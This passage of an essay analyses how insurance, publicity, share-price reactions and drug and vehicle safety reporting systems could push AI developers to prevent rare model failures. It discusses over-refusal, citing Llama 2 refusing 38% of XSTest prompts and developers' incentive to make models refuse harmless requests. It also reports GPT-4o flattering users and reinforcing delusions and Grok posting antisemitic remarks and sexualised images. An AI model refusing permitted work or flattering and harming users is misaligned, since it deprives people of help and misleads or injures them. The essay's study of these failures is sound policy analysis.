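Certification could help even with failures that customers can't see. An insurer that must pay when a model fails has a reason to test the model properly before vouching for it, so buyers can trust the insurer's certificate more than the developer's own assurance. The certificate could give a careful developer credible proof of safety, which is otherwise hard to produce.

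Trout recommends that governments require the largest developers to buy insurance against catastrophes, preferably from a single specialist insurer that the developers own together. A developer could not meet the requirement by setting up an insurer that covered only itself. Trout does not expect this arrangement to appear without a law. The insurance would deliberately exclude routine risks, so the amount a developer paid for scattered failures would still depend on how many victims made a claim.

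## Whether publicity punishes rare failures too much or too little

An insurer pays only when a victim makes a claim, but news of a failure can drive away a developer's customers even if nobody does. After one person posts a screenshot, millions of people can see the failure within a day, though almost none of them would ever have encountered it themselves. Publicity could therefore supply some of the penalty that contracts and insurance leave out, but it could also supply far too much, because people don't share failures in proportion to the harm the failures cause.

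### What the right penalty would be

As before, let q be the chance that any one failure becomes widely known. Let L be the loss the developer then suffers, and h the harm that an average failure does. The developer expects to lose qL per failure. If publicity is the only penalty, the developer's incentive is right when

qL = h,

because α, which is qL/h, is then exactly 1. In the running example h is $10,000. If one failure in 100,000 becomes news, each news story would have to cost the developer $1 billion.

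Two invented failures miss this target in opposite directions:

| | Ridiculous recipe | Wrong dose of medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of an average failure, h | $1 | $10,000 |
| Chance that it becomes news, q | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Loss if it becomes news, L | $1 million | $100 million |
| Expected loss per failure, qL | $100 | $10 |
| Share of harm the seller bears, α | 100 | 0.001 |

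A story about a wrong dose costs this developer 100 times as much as a story about a bad recipe. But stories about wrong doses are so rare that the developer would still pay ten times as much to prevent a bad recipe as to prevent a wrong dose.

The test also assumes that every story costs the developer the same amount, but a second scandal may cost much less than the first. Suppose a developer loses $1 billion for its first scandal of the year and nothing for later ones. In the earlier example with the same q, cutting failures to a tenth lowered the yearly chance of a scandal from 97% to about 31%. That would save the developer about $670 million and spare everyone else nearly $3.3 billion in harm. α for that improvement is only about 0.2, even though the first scandal costs the developer exactly the right amount.

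### Which failures spread

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this shortcut the availability heuristic. In an experiment they published in 1973, people heard the names of 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 who were then asked which group was larger, 80 wrongly chose the more famous one.

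Fame probably draws attention to failures by ChatGPT or Google in the same way. A failure also spreads more easily if it is funny or shocking, fits in one screenshot, and needs no expertise to recognise. Almost anyone can tell that advice to put glue on pizza is wrong, but few people would notice an incorrect tax threshold, and fewer would share it.

Private harms are also harder to publicize because the victim has to reveal something embarrassing. Somebody who took bad advice about debt, sex or suicidal thoughts would have to show strangers the whole conversation. Other failures, such as an agent cancelling an appointment, may leave nothing to show in a screenshot. When GPT-4o became too flattering, its praise for a soggy cereal cafe was much easier to share than a conversation that had reinforced somebody's delusion. Severe harm sometimes becomes news, but often only after a family sues,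 as with the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths.

Once a story starts to spread, it can grow without new evidence. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes two ways this happens. People who know little about a risk adopt what others seem to believe, and people who have doubts keep quiet to avoid disapproval. Both make the alarming view more common in public, so people recall examples more easily and the risk seems larger. Kuran and Sunstein call this process an availability cascade and add that activists, companies and officials sometimes start one deliberately.

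Their cases include Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated that about one in 4,200 preschool children exposed to it would develop cancer by the age of six. The television programme *60 Minutes* publicised the claim in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. The US Environmental Protection Agency put the risk at one in 111,000 and later at one in 250,000, but demand for apples had plummeted before it announced the first figure. Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months. Any grower who had never used Alar would have suffered too, since shoppers were avoiding apples in general.

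Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that some scientists defended the evidence against Alar, and say that cascades can do good by drawing attention to long-ignored problems. The same heuristic can produce neglect as well as panic. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, explain that people may take excessive precautions when they can recall a relevant event, while other mechanisms push them towards inaction. People have no such event to recall for most dull AI failures.

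*Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) argues that once a risk arouses strong emotion, people's concern hardly varies between one small probability and another. A developer that made its model ten times safer, as Model A is compared with Model B, might then get almost no credit after a frightening story.

### What share prices show

Economists often use event studies to estimate how much bad news costs a company. They compare how the company's shares moved around the day of the news with how they would normally have moved, and treat the difference, called an abnormal return, as the effect of the news.

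The best-known study of this kind, Jarrell and Peltzman's *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985), found that carmakers' shares fell by about 0.8% around the announcement of a major recall. They put the loss at about twelve times the direct cost of the recall, which suggests a large penalty to reputation. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls with corrected data and found little evidence of significant losses.

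Bromiley and Marcus (1989), in *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, made a different objection. They studied 91 major recalls by American carmakers that the *Wall Street Journal* had not foreshadowed, from four two-year periods between 1967 and 1983. Shares fell by an average of 0.64% over two days, close to the earlier result, but rose by 1.11% on the sixth and seventh days after the announcement, which more than cancelled the fall. The two-day loss was significant only in 1977–78, when the regulator was unusually strict, and shares rose after about 40% of the recalls.

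Even a reliable loss might not deter anyone, because a manufacturer also considers the chance that a recall will never happen. Bromiley and Marcus write the expected gain from selling a defective product as

G = I − P × C,

where I is the extra income from not fixing the defect, P the chance of a recall and C its cost. They applied this to the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank was a fire risk. Selling 1.5 million cars without a fix would have brought Ford between $5.3 million and $21 million after legal costs, in 1981 dollars. A 0.64% fall in Ford's value was worth $27 million. So the threat of that fall would deter Ford only if it put the chance of a recall above about 20% on the low estimate of income, or nearly 80% on the high one. Between 1981 and 1987, carmakers recalled only 11% of the vehicles and equipment that the regulator asked them to.

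This condition is also easier to satisfy than the one for the right penalty, because it requires only that a company lose money by selling something dangerous, not that it pay for all the harm. Recalls may still improve safety in ways that share prices don't reflect. Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, in *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, studied 27 carmakers from 1995 to 2011 and found that larger recalls led to fewer injuries and fewer recalls later. The cause could be bad publicity, the cost of repairs, or engineers learning what had gone wrong.

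Cyberattacks resemble rare AI failures more closely, since customers often can't judge a company's defences until an attack succeeds. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024) examined 167 incidents at North American companies between 2012 and 2022. Shares fell by roughly 0.8% over three days. Earlier studies had found a similar fall and treated it as statistically significant, but they had not allowed for the increase in share price volatility after an attack. They also had not allowed for the fact that companies' shares tend to move together, so 100 incidents provide less evidence than 100 independent ones would.

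For 126 of the incidents, the average loss of 0.78% was 2.4 times its standard error before the corrections but only 1.0 times after them, and the usual threshold for statistical significance is about 2. A real loss of 0.8% is still possible, but the data can't distinguish it from chance. Data breaches were a partial exception, with an average loss of about 1.3%, or $1.9 billion. The median loss was only $105 million, however, so a few very large companies dominate the average. Celeny and colleagues also compared ten types of incident, and with that many comparisons, one result this strong could easily be due to chance.

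*The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025), a larger study covering 776 incidents, did find losses. American companies lost an average of $309 million on the day news of an attack appeared. The loss was bigger when the attack was severe and when influential outlets such as CNN reported it. Companies lost more from a first attack than from later ones. This fits the worry that a second scandal does less damage, and it means that a company with many failures loses less per failure.

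*Signalling ESG Misconduct* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit, 2026) found the same pattern in 44,859 news items about environmental, social and governance misconduct at American companies. Shares fell by only 0.08% to 0.12% on average, and by more when the incident was severe or the outlet had a wide reach. The effect of severity is reassuring because it means investors don't react to publicity alone. The effect of reach is harder to interpret, since large outlets may choose the stories that matter most to investors.

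Evidence about AI itself is much weaker. Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, report an average short-term loss of 21%, but from only five American companies. If one had lost 85% of its value for an unrelated reason and the other four had lost 5% each, the average would also be 21%. They also found that companies with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy, but struggling companies may have more incidents.

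Five companies are also too few to show whether investors punish small companies more than large ones, or inaccurate answers more than dangerous ones. If they do both, the penalty would be weakest for the developers with the most users, and weaker for safety failures than for inaccuracy, which buyers can more easily judge for themselves.

### Harm done and price paid

Google's chatbot Bard made one of the most expensive mistakes of this kind, though it harmed nobody as far as anyone knows. In February 2023, a promotional video showed an answer from Bard that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside our solar system, which a telescope in Chile had taken in 2004. Bove (2023) reported in *A robot's $100 billion error* that shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell nearly 8% after Reuters noticed the mistake.

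The fall had other causes besides the mistake. TechCentral reported that a Google event had also "failed to dazzle" and that investors feared the company was losing ground to Microsoft. Even if a minor error about astronomy caused only 1% of the fall, it took $1 billion off Alphabet's value. But investors may have treated the clumsy demonstration as some evidence about who would win a new market. In that case, the loss would be a poor guide to how much money a developer should expect to lose over an ordinary wrong answer.

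In May 2024, people ridiculed AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its search results. One suggested using glue to get cheese to stick to pizza, and another gave a serious answer to a question about how many rocks to eat. Google wrote in a blog post, *AI Overviews*, that practically nobody had asked about rocks before the screenshots spread, and that many other screenshots were fake, including some that showed dangerous advice about depression and smoking while pregnant. Bad publicity can therefore hurt a developer for failures that never happened and that more care could not have prevented.

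Google also said it had found harmful, obscene or otherwise prohibited content on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview. That rate is very low, but it isn't quite p, because it counts each question once however many people ask it. One bad answer to a popular question could reach thousands of people and barely affect the figure. The figure also leaves out most ordinary mistakes.

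Those mistakes are far more common than the famous ones. The start-up Oumi tested AI Overviews for *The New York Times* on 4,326 searches from a standard set of factual questions. Search Engine Land reported that 91% of the answers were correct in February 2026, up from 85% in October. From Google's more than 5 trillion searches a year, it calculated that tens of millions of answers an hour could be wrong. The Decoder gave a more cautious estimate of millions. Neither figure is precise, because the test questions aren't a sample of real searches and not every search produces an Overview. But hardly any of these errors will become a joke, and customers don't seem to have left over the ones that did. In August 2025 Google's head of search claimed in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025) that people were searching more than ever.

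Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, did much more harm in July 2025, when it posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. The company apologised, and within a week the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, along with similar contracts for three rivals. Widespread disgust evidently didn't stop this very large customer from buying.

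Six months later, people used Grok to undress strangers in photographs. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok had posted in nine days, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It found 12,995 sexualised images in the sample and estimated that there were about 3 million in total (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*), including 23,000 that showed children (The Star, *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days*, 2026).

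With a rate of 41% to 65%, this failure was common. It was also very public, because Grok posted the images on X. Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations, and X said it had limited image editing to paying users, although The Star reported that others could still edit images. In the same weeks, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. Most of the victims were not Grok's customers, so even intense publicity gave the people paying for Grok little selfish reason to leave.

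The robotaxi company Cruise, which General Motors owned, lost far more over one injury. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles let Cruise keep operating for three weeks, then suspended its permits on 24 October. The department called the cars unsafe and also accused Cruise of withholding footage of the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the full video. Lawyers it hired to investigate found that staff had tried to play the video over a poor connection and had not pointed out the dragging.

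Cruise's chief executive resigned and the company cut about a quarter of its staff. It later paid a $1.5 million settlement to the federal safety regulator and a $500,000 criminal fine, both over how it had reported the crash. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, and blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding.

No one can say how much Cruise would have lost if it had described the dragging clearly on the first day, but the three-week delay and the reasons for the fines suggest that it would have lost much less. If so, other companies have learned mainly that misleading a regulator is expensive. That lesson is useful, but it gives them less reason to prevent the next crash than the collapse of a $10 billion project might suggest.

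In October 2026, Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk on the basis of its own tests, rather than a crash or a viral screenshot. A group like this can make private and shameful harms public without asking any victim to come forward, which raises q for failures that otherwise stay hidden. Campaigners also started the scare over Alar that Kuran and Sunstein describe. Parents can't tell from a group's own tests whether a warning is about right or sixty times too strong, because the tests don't measure how often the failures happen in real use. It is too early to know what the verdict will cost OpenAI.

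### Fixing too much and fixing too little

A developer can avoid embarrassing answers by having its model answer fewer questions. People mock silly refusals, but refusals rarely make the news, so a developer that fears publicity may make its model refuse too much.

In the running example, suppose each harmless answer is worth 20 cents to the user. If the developer made its model refuse 5% of harmless requests, users would lose $3.65 billion a year, as much as all the model's failures cost. Refusing 0.5% would cost them $365 million, which would be worthwhile if it prevented more than a tenth of the harm.

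Early chatbots could be very cautious. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, which includes 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. By 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude models refused well under 1% of harmless test requests. The two tests used different requests, so comparing them doesn't show how much models improved, and neither test measures how often a model refuses ordinary requests. But Llama 2's high refusal rate applied only to requests designed to be confusing.

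Google also responded to the ridicule of 2024 partly by showing fewer AI Overviews. According to figures from the search analytics company BrightEdge in TechRadar's *Is your search getting better?*, the share of searches with an AI Overview fell from 11% to under 7% during June. The share had been falling since April, before the embarrassing screenshots, so the drop may not all be overcorrection. Nobody outside Google can tell how many of the missing summaries would have been useful. Google said at the time that it had made more than a dozen technical changes rather than just fixing queries one by one.

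Publicity can also lead to a fix that is too narrow. In January 2026 *The Guardian* found that AI Overviews gave misleading normal ranges for liver tests because they didn't account for age, sex or ethnicity. A patient with a serious disease could have concluded that a bad result was fine. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) reported that Google had removed the summaries only for specific search phrases. According to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*, slightly different wordings of the same question could still produce a summary.

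## How drug safety systems find one-in-a-million harms

Publicity mostly exposes failures that make good stories. Medicine has a more systematic way to find harms that no single patient, doctor or trial could detect. Since the 1960s, governments have collected reports of suspected side effects and searched them for patterns. A regulator that finds a pattern can act without waiting for customers to leave or victims to sue.

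### Why trials miss rare harms

Companies usually test a new drug on a few thousand people before selling it. A trial of 3,000 patients has only a 0.3% chance of including a case of a one-in-a-million reaction. If no patient has the reaction, researchers can conclude from the rule of three only that it probably affects fewer than 1 in 1,000 people.

The task is harder when the illness also has other causes, because researchers then have to show that it is more common with the drug than without it. RotaShield was a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives results from 27 trials of RotaShield and similar vaccines. In those trials, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a blockage in which the bowel folds in on itself, compared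 with one of 4,633 infants who received a placebo. The rate was more than twice as high with the vaccine, but six cases were too few to rule out chance.

A later rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, was tested in a trial of 71,725 infants, as Damlo reported in *CDC Reports on Postmarketing Safety of the Rotateq Vaccine* (2007). Researchers can use a trial of that size to look for a harm that affects around 1 in 10,000 infants. They would need about 7 million infants to expect as many cases of a one-in-a-million harm.

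### How reports reach regulators

Countries began to collect reports of suspected drug reactions after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects. The Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Denmark were the first, according to *Pharmacists’ Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia*. In Britain, doctors and patients send these reports to the medicines regulator, the MHRA, through the Yellow Card scheme. America has had separate systems for drugs (FAERS) and vaccines (VAERS).

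If a woman in America develops a rash after starting a new drug, she or her doctor can report it directly to the regulator on suspicion alone. If either of them tells the manufacturer instead, the manufacturer must by law report it. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, describes this mixture of compulsory and voluntary reporting as a way to reduce the gaps that purely voluntary systems leave. National schemes also send reports to VigiBase, a World Health Organization (WHO) database, so a reaction too rare to stand out in one country may stand out in the combined figures.

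America's drug regulator, the FDA, used to process about 6 million reports a year in seven databases. In March 2026 it began combining them into a single system, AEMS, which publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly.

### Finding the reports that stand out

With so many reports, regulators need a way to decide which drugs to investigate. Disproportionality analysis looks for a reaction that makes up an unusually large share of the reports on one drug. This invented database holds 100,000 reports:

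| | Reports that name the reaction | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected drug | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 200 | 98,800 | 99,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio, which *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset* says the MHRA uses, is

(30/1,000) ÷ (200/99,000) ≈ 15.

If people named the reaction as often for this drug as for the others, about two of its 1,000 reports would mention it. The usual rule, which *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* sets out, requires at least three reports of the reaction, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic (a measure of how far the numbers depart from chance) of at least 4. This drug easily meets all three criteria, and the 95% confidence interval for its ratio runs from about 10 to 22.

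Regulators call the result a signal. The WHO's definition, which *Neurological Adverse Events Associated with the Use of Janus Kinase Inhibitors* quotes, requires only a possible causal relationship. For example, the illness that the drug treats might be causing the reaction instead.

The ratio also doesn't show how common the reaction is, because the database doesn't count the people who took the drug and stayed well. *Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines* warns that the method can't estimate the real risk for this reason. With the same ratio of 15, 30 cases would be about 1 in 3,300 if 100,000 people took the drug, and one in a million if 30 million did.

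Unrelated reports can also hide a signal. If 9,000 people reported that the same drug made them feel sick, the 30 reports would become 0.3% of the drug's total, and the ratio would fall to 1.5, below the threshold, even though the drug would be as dangerous as before.

Drug safety systems can also raise false alarms. A regulator that checked 1,000 drugs for 1,000 reactions would make a million comparisons. If its test flagged 1 in 100 harmless drug-reaction pairs by chance, the regulator would have about 10,000 false signals to investigate. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* uses a statistical correction for making many comparisons, but this makes the test stricter, so it can also miss real reactions.

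### RotaShield and the missing reports

RotaShield went on sale in America in the autumn of 1998. By early July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception in vaccinated infants. All the infants recovered, but eight needed surgery to unfold the bowel. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, so 14 to 16 infants would have developed the condition within a week of a dose by chance alone, according to CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*. The reports included only 11 such cases, so at face value the vaccine looked harmless.

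However, CDC knew that VAERS received reports of only some cases. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had compared known drug reactions with the number reported. They found a median under-reporting rate of 94%, according to *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*. Even for specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%. In Canada, doctors and others reported only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

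Under-reporting doesn't change the proportional reporting ratio if the reporting rate is the same for every drug and reaction, because all four numbers in the table shrink by the same factor. But it makes a simple count like CDC's far too low. If doctors had reported 15% of the RotaShield cases, 11 reports would represent about 73 cases, roughly five times the number expected by chance.

The timing was also suspicious, since 12 of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. CDC therefore looked for cases in medical records. At Kaiser Permanente in northern California, the rate in the week after vaccination was 5.7 times the rate in unvaccinated infants, after adjusting for age. But that estimate was based on a single case, and its confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50. Records in Minnesota gave a similar rate. None of the evidence was conclusive, but in July CDC recommended that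 doctors postpone the vaccine until November.

Two larger investigations then showed that the risk rose 20- to 30-fold in the two weeks after the first dose. The CDC estimated one or two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants, and the manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October 1999.

Whether to stop using the vaccine also depended on how much illness it could prevent. Giving it to all of the roughly 4 million babies born in America each year would have caused 400 to 800 extra obstructions annually. Rotavirus hospitalized about 50,000 American children each year and killed 20. CDC explains that intussusception is serious, but doctors thought they could prevent most severe complications of rotavirus by giving fluids. In countries where many more children died of rotavirus, continuing to use the vaccine could have been justified even with the same rate of obstructions.

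### Six cases in 6.8 million doses

The Johnson & Johnson covid vaccine caused a much rarer harm, yet officials acted on fewer reports. On 13 April 2021, the *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Schuchat and Marks, 2021) recommended a pause after six cases in more than 6.8 million doses, or about one in 1.1 million. All six patients were women aged 18 to 48 who fell ill 6 to 13 days after the injection.

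Each patient had a clot in the veins that drain the brain and a low count of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. Doctors very rarely see the two together, so even six cases stood out. Doctors also needed to know about the cases quickly, because heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could be dangerous for these patients. Officials lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning.

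Six extra heart attacks among 6.8 million vaccinated people would have gone unnoticed. Almost a million Americans are hospitalized with a heart attack each year, so roughly 800 heart attack hospitalizations would be expected among any 6.8 million people in a given two weeks, even without a vaccine. That number would vary by a few dozen from one two-week period to the next.

### Vioxx and the common illness

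Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. The following year, a trial called VIGOR compared it with naproxen, an older painkiller. Karha and Topol put the relative risk of cardiovascular harm with Vioxx at 2.38. Merck's researchers suggested that naproxen had protected patients' hearts, according to NEJM Clinician. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether they were right.

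The answer came from APPROVe, a trial that gave 2,600 patients either Vioxx or a placebo to see whether the drug prevented growths in the colon. Vioxx nearly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck withdrew it in September 2004, after more than 80 million people had taken it, according to *Failing the Public Health* (2004). Trials with 10,054 vaccinated infants had missed RotaShield's harm, but the smaller APPROVe trial could detect Vioxx's because nearly doubling the risk of a common illness produces many extra cases.

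Yet the same illness was very hard for doctors to recognise as a side effect in ordinary practice, because a heart attack in a 65-year-old with arthritis is not surprising. Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues (2007) say in *The Tell-Tale Heart* that a doctor in the early 2000s would have been very unlikely to blame Vioxx for the heart attack and report it.

How easily a harm stands out depends on how distinctive it is as well as how often it happens. David Graham, a drug safety official at the FDA, estimated that Vioxx might have killed 26,000 to 55,600 Americans, though the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that his superior disputed the figures. Even a tenth of the lower estimate would be 2,600 deaths, far more harm than the six clots that stopped a vaccination programme within weeks.

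Vioxx prescriptions also stayed high after the VIGOR results came out in 2000, which counts against the view that customers abandon a product once they hear of a danger. According to Brownstein and colleagues, American pharmacists filled 20.6 million prescriptions for the drug in 2000, 25.4 million in 2001 and 19.8 million in 2003. Merck's explanation of the results had given doctors a reason to keep prescribing Vioxx, and patients could not check that explanation themselves.

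### Searching health records

Voluntary reports depend on somebody suspecting the drug. Active surveillance avoids this by starting from health records. Researchers choose a drug and an illness, find everyone in the records who took the drug, and count how many later developed the illness. Because the records include people who stayed well, researchers can calculate the rate of illness, which they can't do from voluntary reports alone. They compare this rate with the rate in similar patients who took something else.

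The FDA looks for rare drug harms through a system called Sentinel. Participating insurers and health systems keep their own records, run the FDA's analyses on them and send back summaries. The Vaccine Safety Datalink does similar work for vaccines and repeats its tests as new data arrive, so it can detect harms sooner.

Such records could reveal the danger of Vioxx. KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says* describes a study Graham led that used the records of 1.39 million Kaiser patients, including 26,748 who had taken Vioxx. High doses tripled the risk of heart attacks and sudden cardiac death. Researchers who use records must still account for other differences between people who take a drug and people who don't, which trials address by assigning patients at random.

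Brownstein and colleagues tried a simpler method that doesn't require data on who took the drug. They tracked heart attacks at two Boston hospitals and added up each month's excess over the average for 1997 and 1998. The total first crossed their alarm level in January 2000, eight months after Vioxx went on sale. It rose above that level again in November and stayed there until the month after the drug's withdrawal. The rate of heart attacks was 18.5% higher while Vioxx was on the market than before and after.

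The drug probably can't explain a rise that large, though. In 2001 pharmacists filled about 52 million prescriptions for Vioxx and Celebrex, a similar drug. If each lasted a month, about 4.4 million people were taking one of them at any time, or roughly 2% of American adults. Doubling their risk would raise total heart attacks by about 2%, or perhaps a few times that, since the patients were older than average. Something else must have contributed, so the study is better evidence of how an alarm could work than of how much harm Vioxx did. The researchers also knew which illness to look for.

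### How AI differs from a drug

Developers replace AI models every few months, while the investigation of RotaShield took almost a year and that of Vioxx took five years. But AI systems also have far more uses to learn from. The model in the running example fails 1,000 times a day. If people reported 6% of those failures, the median reporting rate for drug reactions, a regulator would receive six reports within two and a half hours.

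A developer might have trouble finding the genuine reports of a rare failure. If one in 100,000 of a model's billion daily uses led to a mistaken or trivial complaint, 60 genuine reports a day would arrive among 10,000 others. Disproportionality analysis could help by comparing the failure's share of complaints about that model with its share of complaints about rival models. If those shares were 0.6% and 0.1%, the ratio would be 6.

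The 6% figure is probably too high for chatbots. A patient with a clot sees a doctor, who orders scans and blood tests and may know where to report the result. Most people use chatbots without a professional involved, and they often approve of replies that distort their view of reality, so they may not report them. Even when a doctor is involved, *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2025) expects under-reporting, and adds that regulators can't track whether clinicians use a medical model for purposes or patients it was not approved for.

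Every dose of a vaccine should be the same, but a chatbot's answers vary, so an investigator may be unable to reproduce a reported failure. A useful report would therefore include the conversation, the date and the model version.

Developers can count every use, which gives them a great advantage over drug regulators. If users reported 40 dangerous doses in 200 million health conversations with one version and 120 in 200 million with the next, the developer would know that the rate of reports had tripled. It could also search the logs for unreported cases, much as researchers search health records. But the logs usually end with the conversation, whereas health records often show what happened to the patient. A system closer to Sentinel would link chat logs to health records for users who consented, but the users at greatest risk might be the least likely to consent.

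AI harms are also easier to trace when they are distinctive. If an agent deletes a company's database, there is little doubt about the cause. A chatbot that slightly raised the risk of suicide would be harder to identify, as Vioxx was, because many people die by suicide anyway. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) cites a December 2025 survey in which 32% of American adults had used chatbots for health information. Nearly 50,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If they used chatbots at the same rate, about 16,000 of them would be users even if chatbots had no effect on suicide. Only a comparison with similar people who didn't use chatbots could show whether the overall risk had risen.

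### Proposals for AI versions

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls adverse event reporting a critical first step towards judging the costs and benefits of regulation. Researchers have since worked out in more detail how such reporting could work.

Gailmard and colleagues would require the main developers to report a short list of severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches, and let users and deployers report other problems voluntarily. They warn that a broader duty would overwhelm regulators with low-quality reports. They also want to protect people who report, as American aviation does by sparing pilots some penalties. This would ease developers' fear that a record of failures will end up in court. However, the protection would have to cover only the act of reporting, because also covering the harm would lower α.

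Collecting reports achieves little unless somebody looks for patterns in them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) compares VAERS with the complaints database of America's Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply. Academics have found troubling patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action that came from such patterns. An AI developer could likewise answer every complaint without fixing the cause. Dai and colleagues suggest that a developer, a large customer such as a hospital, or an outside body could run a reporting system for AI. The developer would have the best information and could fix the model, but it could also ignore what it found.

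Reports can also reveal which users a system harms most. An earlier paper, *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025), compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the users. Suppose a group's share of the reports is at least 1.75 times its share of the users, and it files at most 1.25 times the average number of reports per harmful event. Its risk of harm is then at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25, or 1.4, times the average.

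They tested the method on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after covid vaccination. Depending on the version of the test, it would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 between late February and late April 2021, after 34 to 111 reports. But they already knew which reaction to examine, and health agencies knew roughly how many young men had received the vaccine, whereas an AI developer doesn't know how many of its users are prone to psychosis. The method also takes longer to flag a small group than a large one with the same relative risk, which is a drawback if AI failures affect only one user in 1,000.

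Two other proposals borrow from public health more broadly. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) treats the number of AI incidents as a noisy signal. Experts would use it, with help from statistical models, to judge what phase a problem had reached. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* calls for a public register where health professionals, consumers and family members could report harm from chatbots. Including families could matter a great deal because someone whose chatbot has confirmed a delusion is unlikely to report it, but a parent or partner might.

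## How vehicle defects are found, and why some were missed for years

A carmaker learns about many of its cars' failures through routine business, whereas a drug company may never hear about a patient's reaction. Dealers bill the carmaker for warranty repairs, its technicians report odd faults, and lawyers write to it after crashes. It therefore has information about many cars, while each owner sees only one. An AI developer with logs of its customers' conversations has a similar advantage, so car defects are a good test of whether a seller with aggregate data will find and fix rare failures.

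### From a complaint to a recall

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall, though manufacturers start most recalls themselves. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, describes how the agency looked for defects at the time:

1. Owners complain through a website, a hotline or by letter.
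2. Every quarter, manufacturers file early-warning data. They count warranty claims, complaints, property damage claims and dealers' reports, and they report every claim that a vehicle killed or injured someone.
3. Screeners search both sources for patterns and propose investigations. They consider the number of complaints per vehicle built, how bad the consequences could be, and whether a faulty part might be the cause.
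4. Senior staff decide which proposals to pursue.
5. Investigators decide whether a recall is warranted. If it is, the manufacturer must notify owners and repair the vehicles free of charge.

Manufacturers submit early-warning data under the TREAD Act of 2000, and NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002) sets out the detailed rules. NHTSA knows how many vehicles of each model exist, so it can calculate how often problems are reported per vehicle. Drug regulators usually lack a comparable count of the people taking a drug.

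In practice, each step lost information. NHTSA received nearly 78,000 complaints in 2014, and one employee did the first review of them all, about 330 per working day. He judged each within seconds and set aside about 90%. He estimated that owners named the wrong part in 50% to 75% of complaints. Manufacturers had to sort faults into 24 broad categories, although a car may have more than 15,000 components. Some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" to avoid reporting a fire. One manufacturer left out about 1,700 death and injury claims. NHTSA had never used its power to inspect manufacturers' records for missing data.

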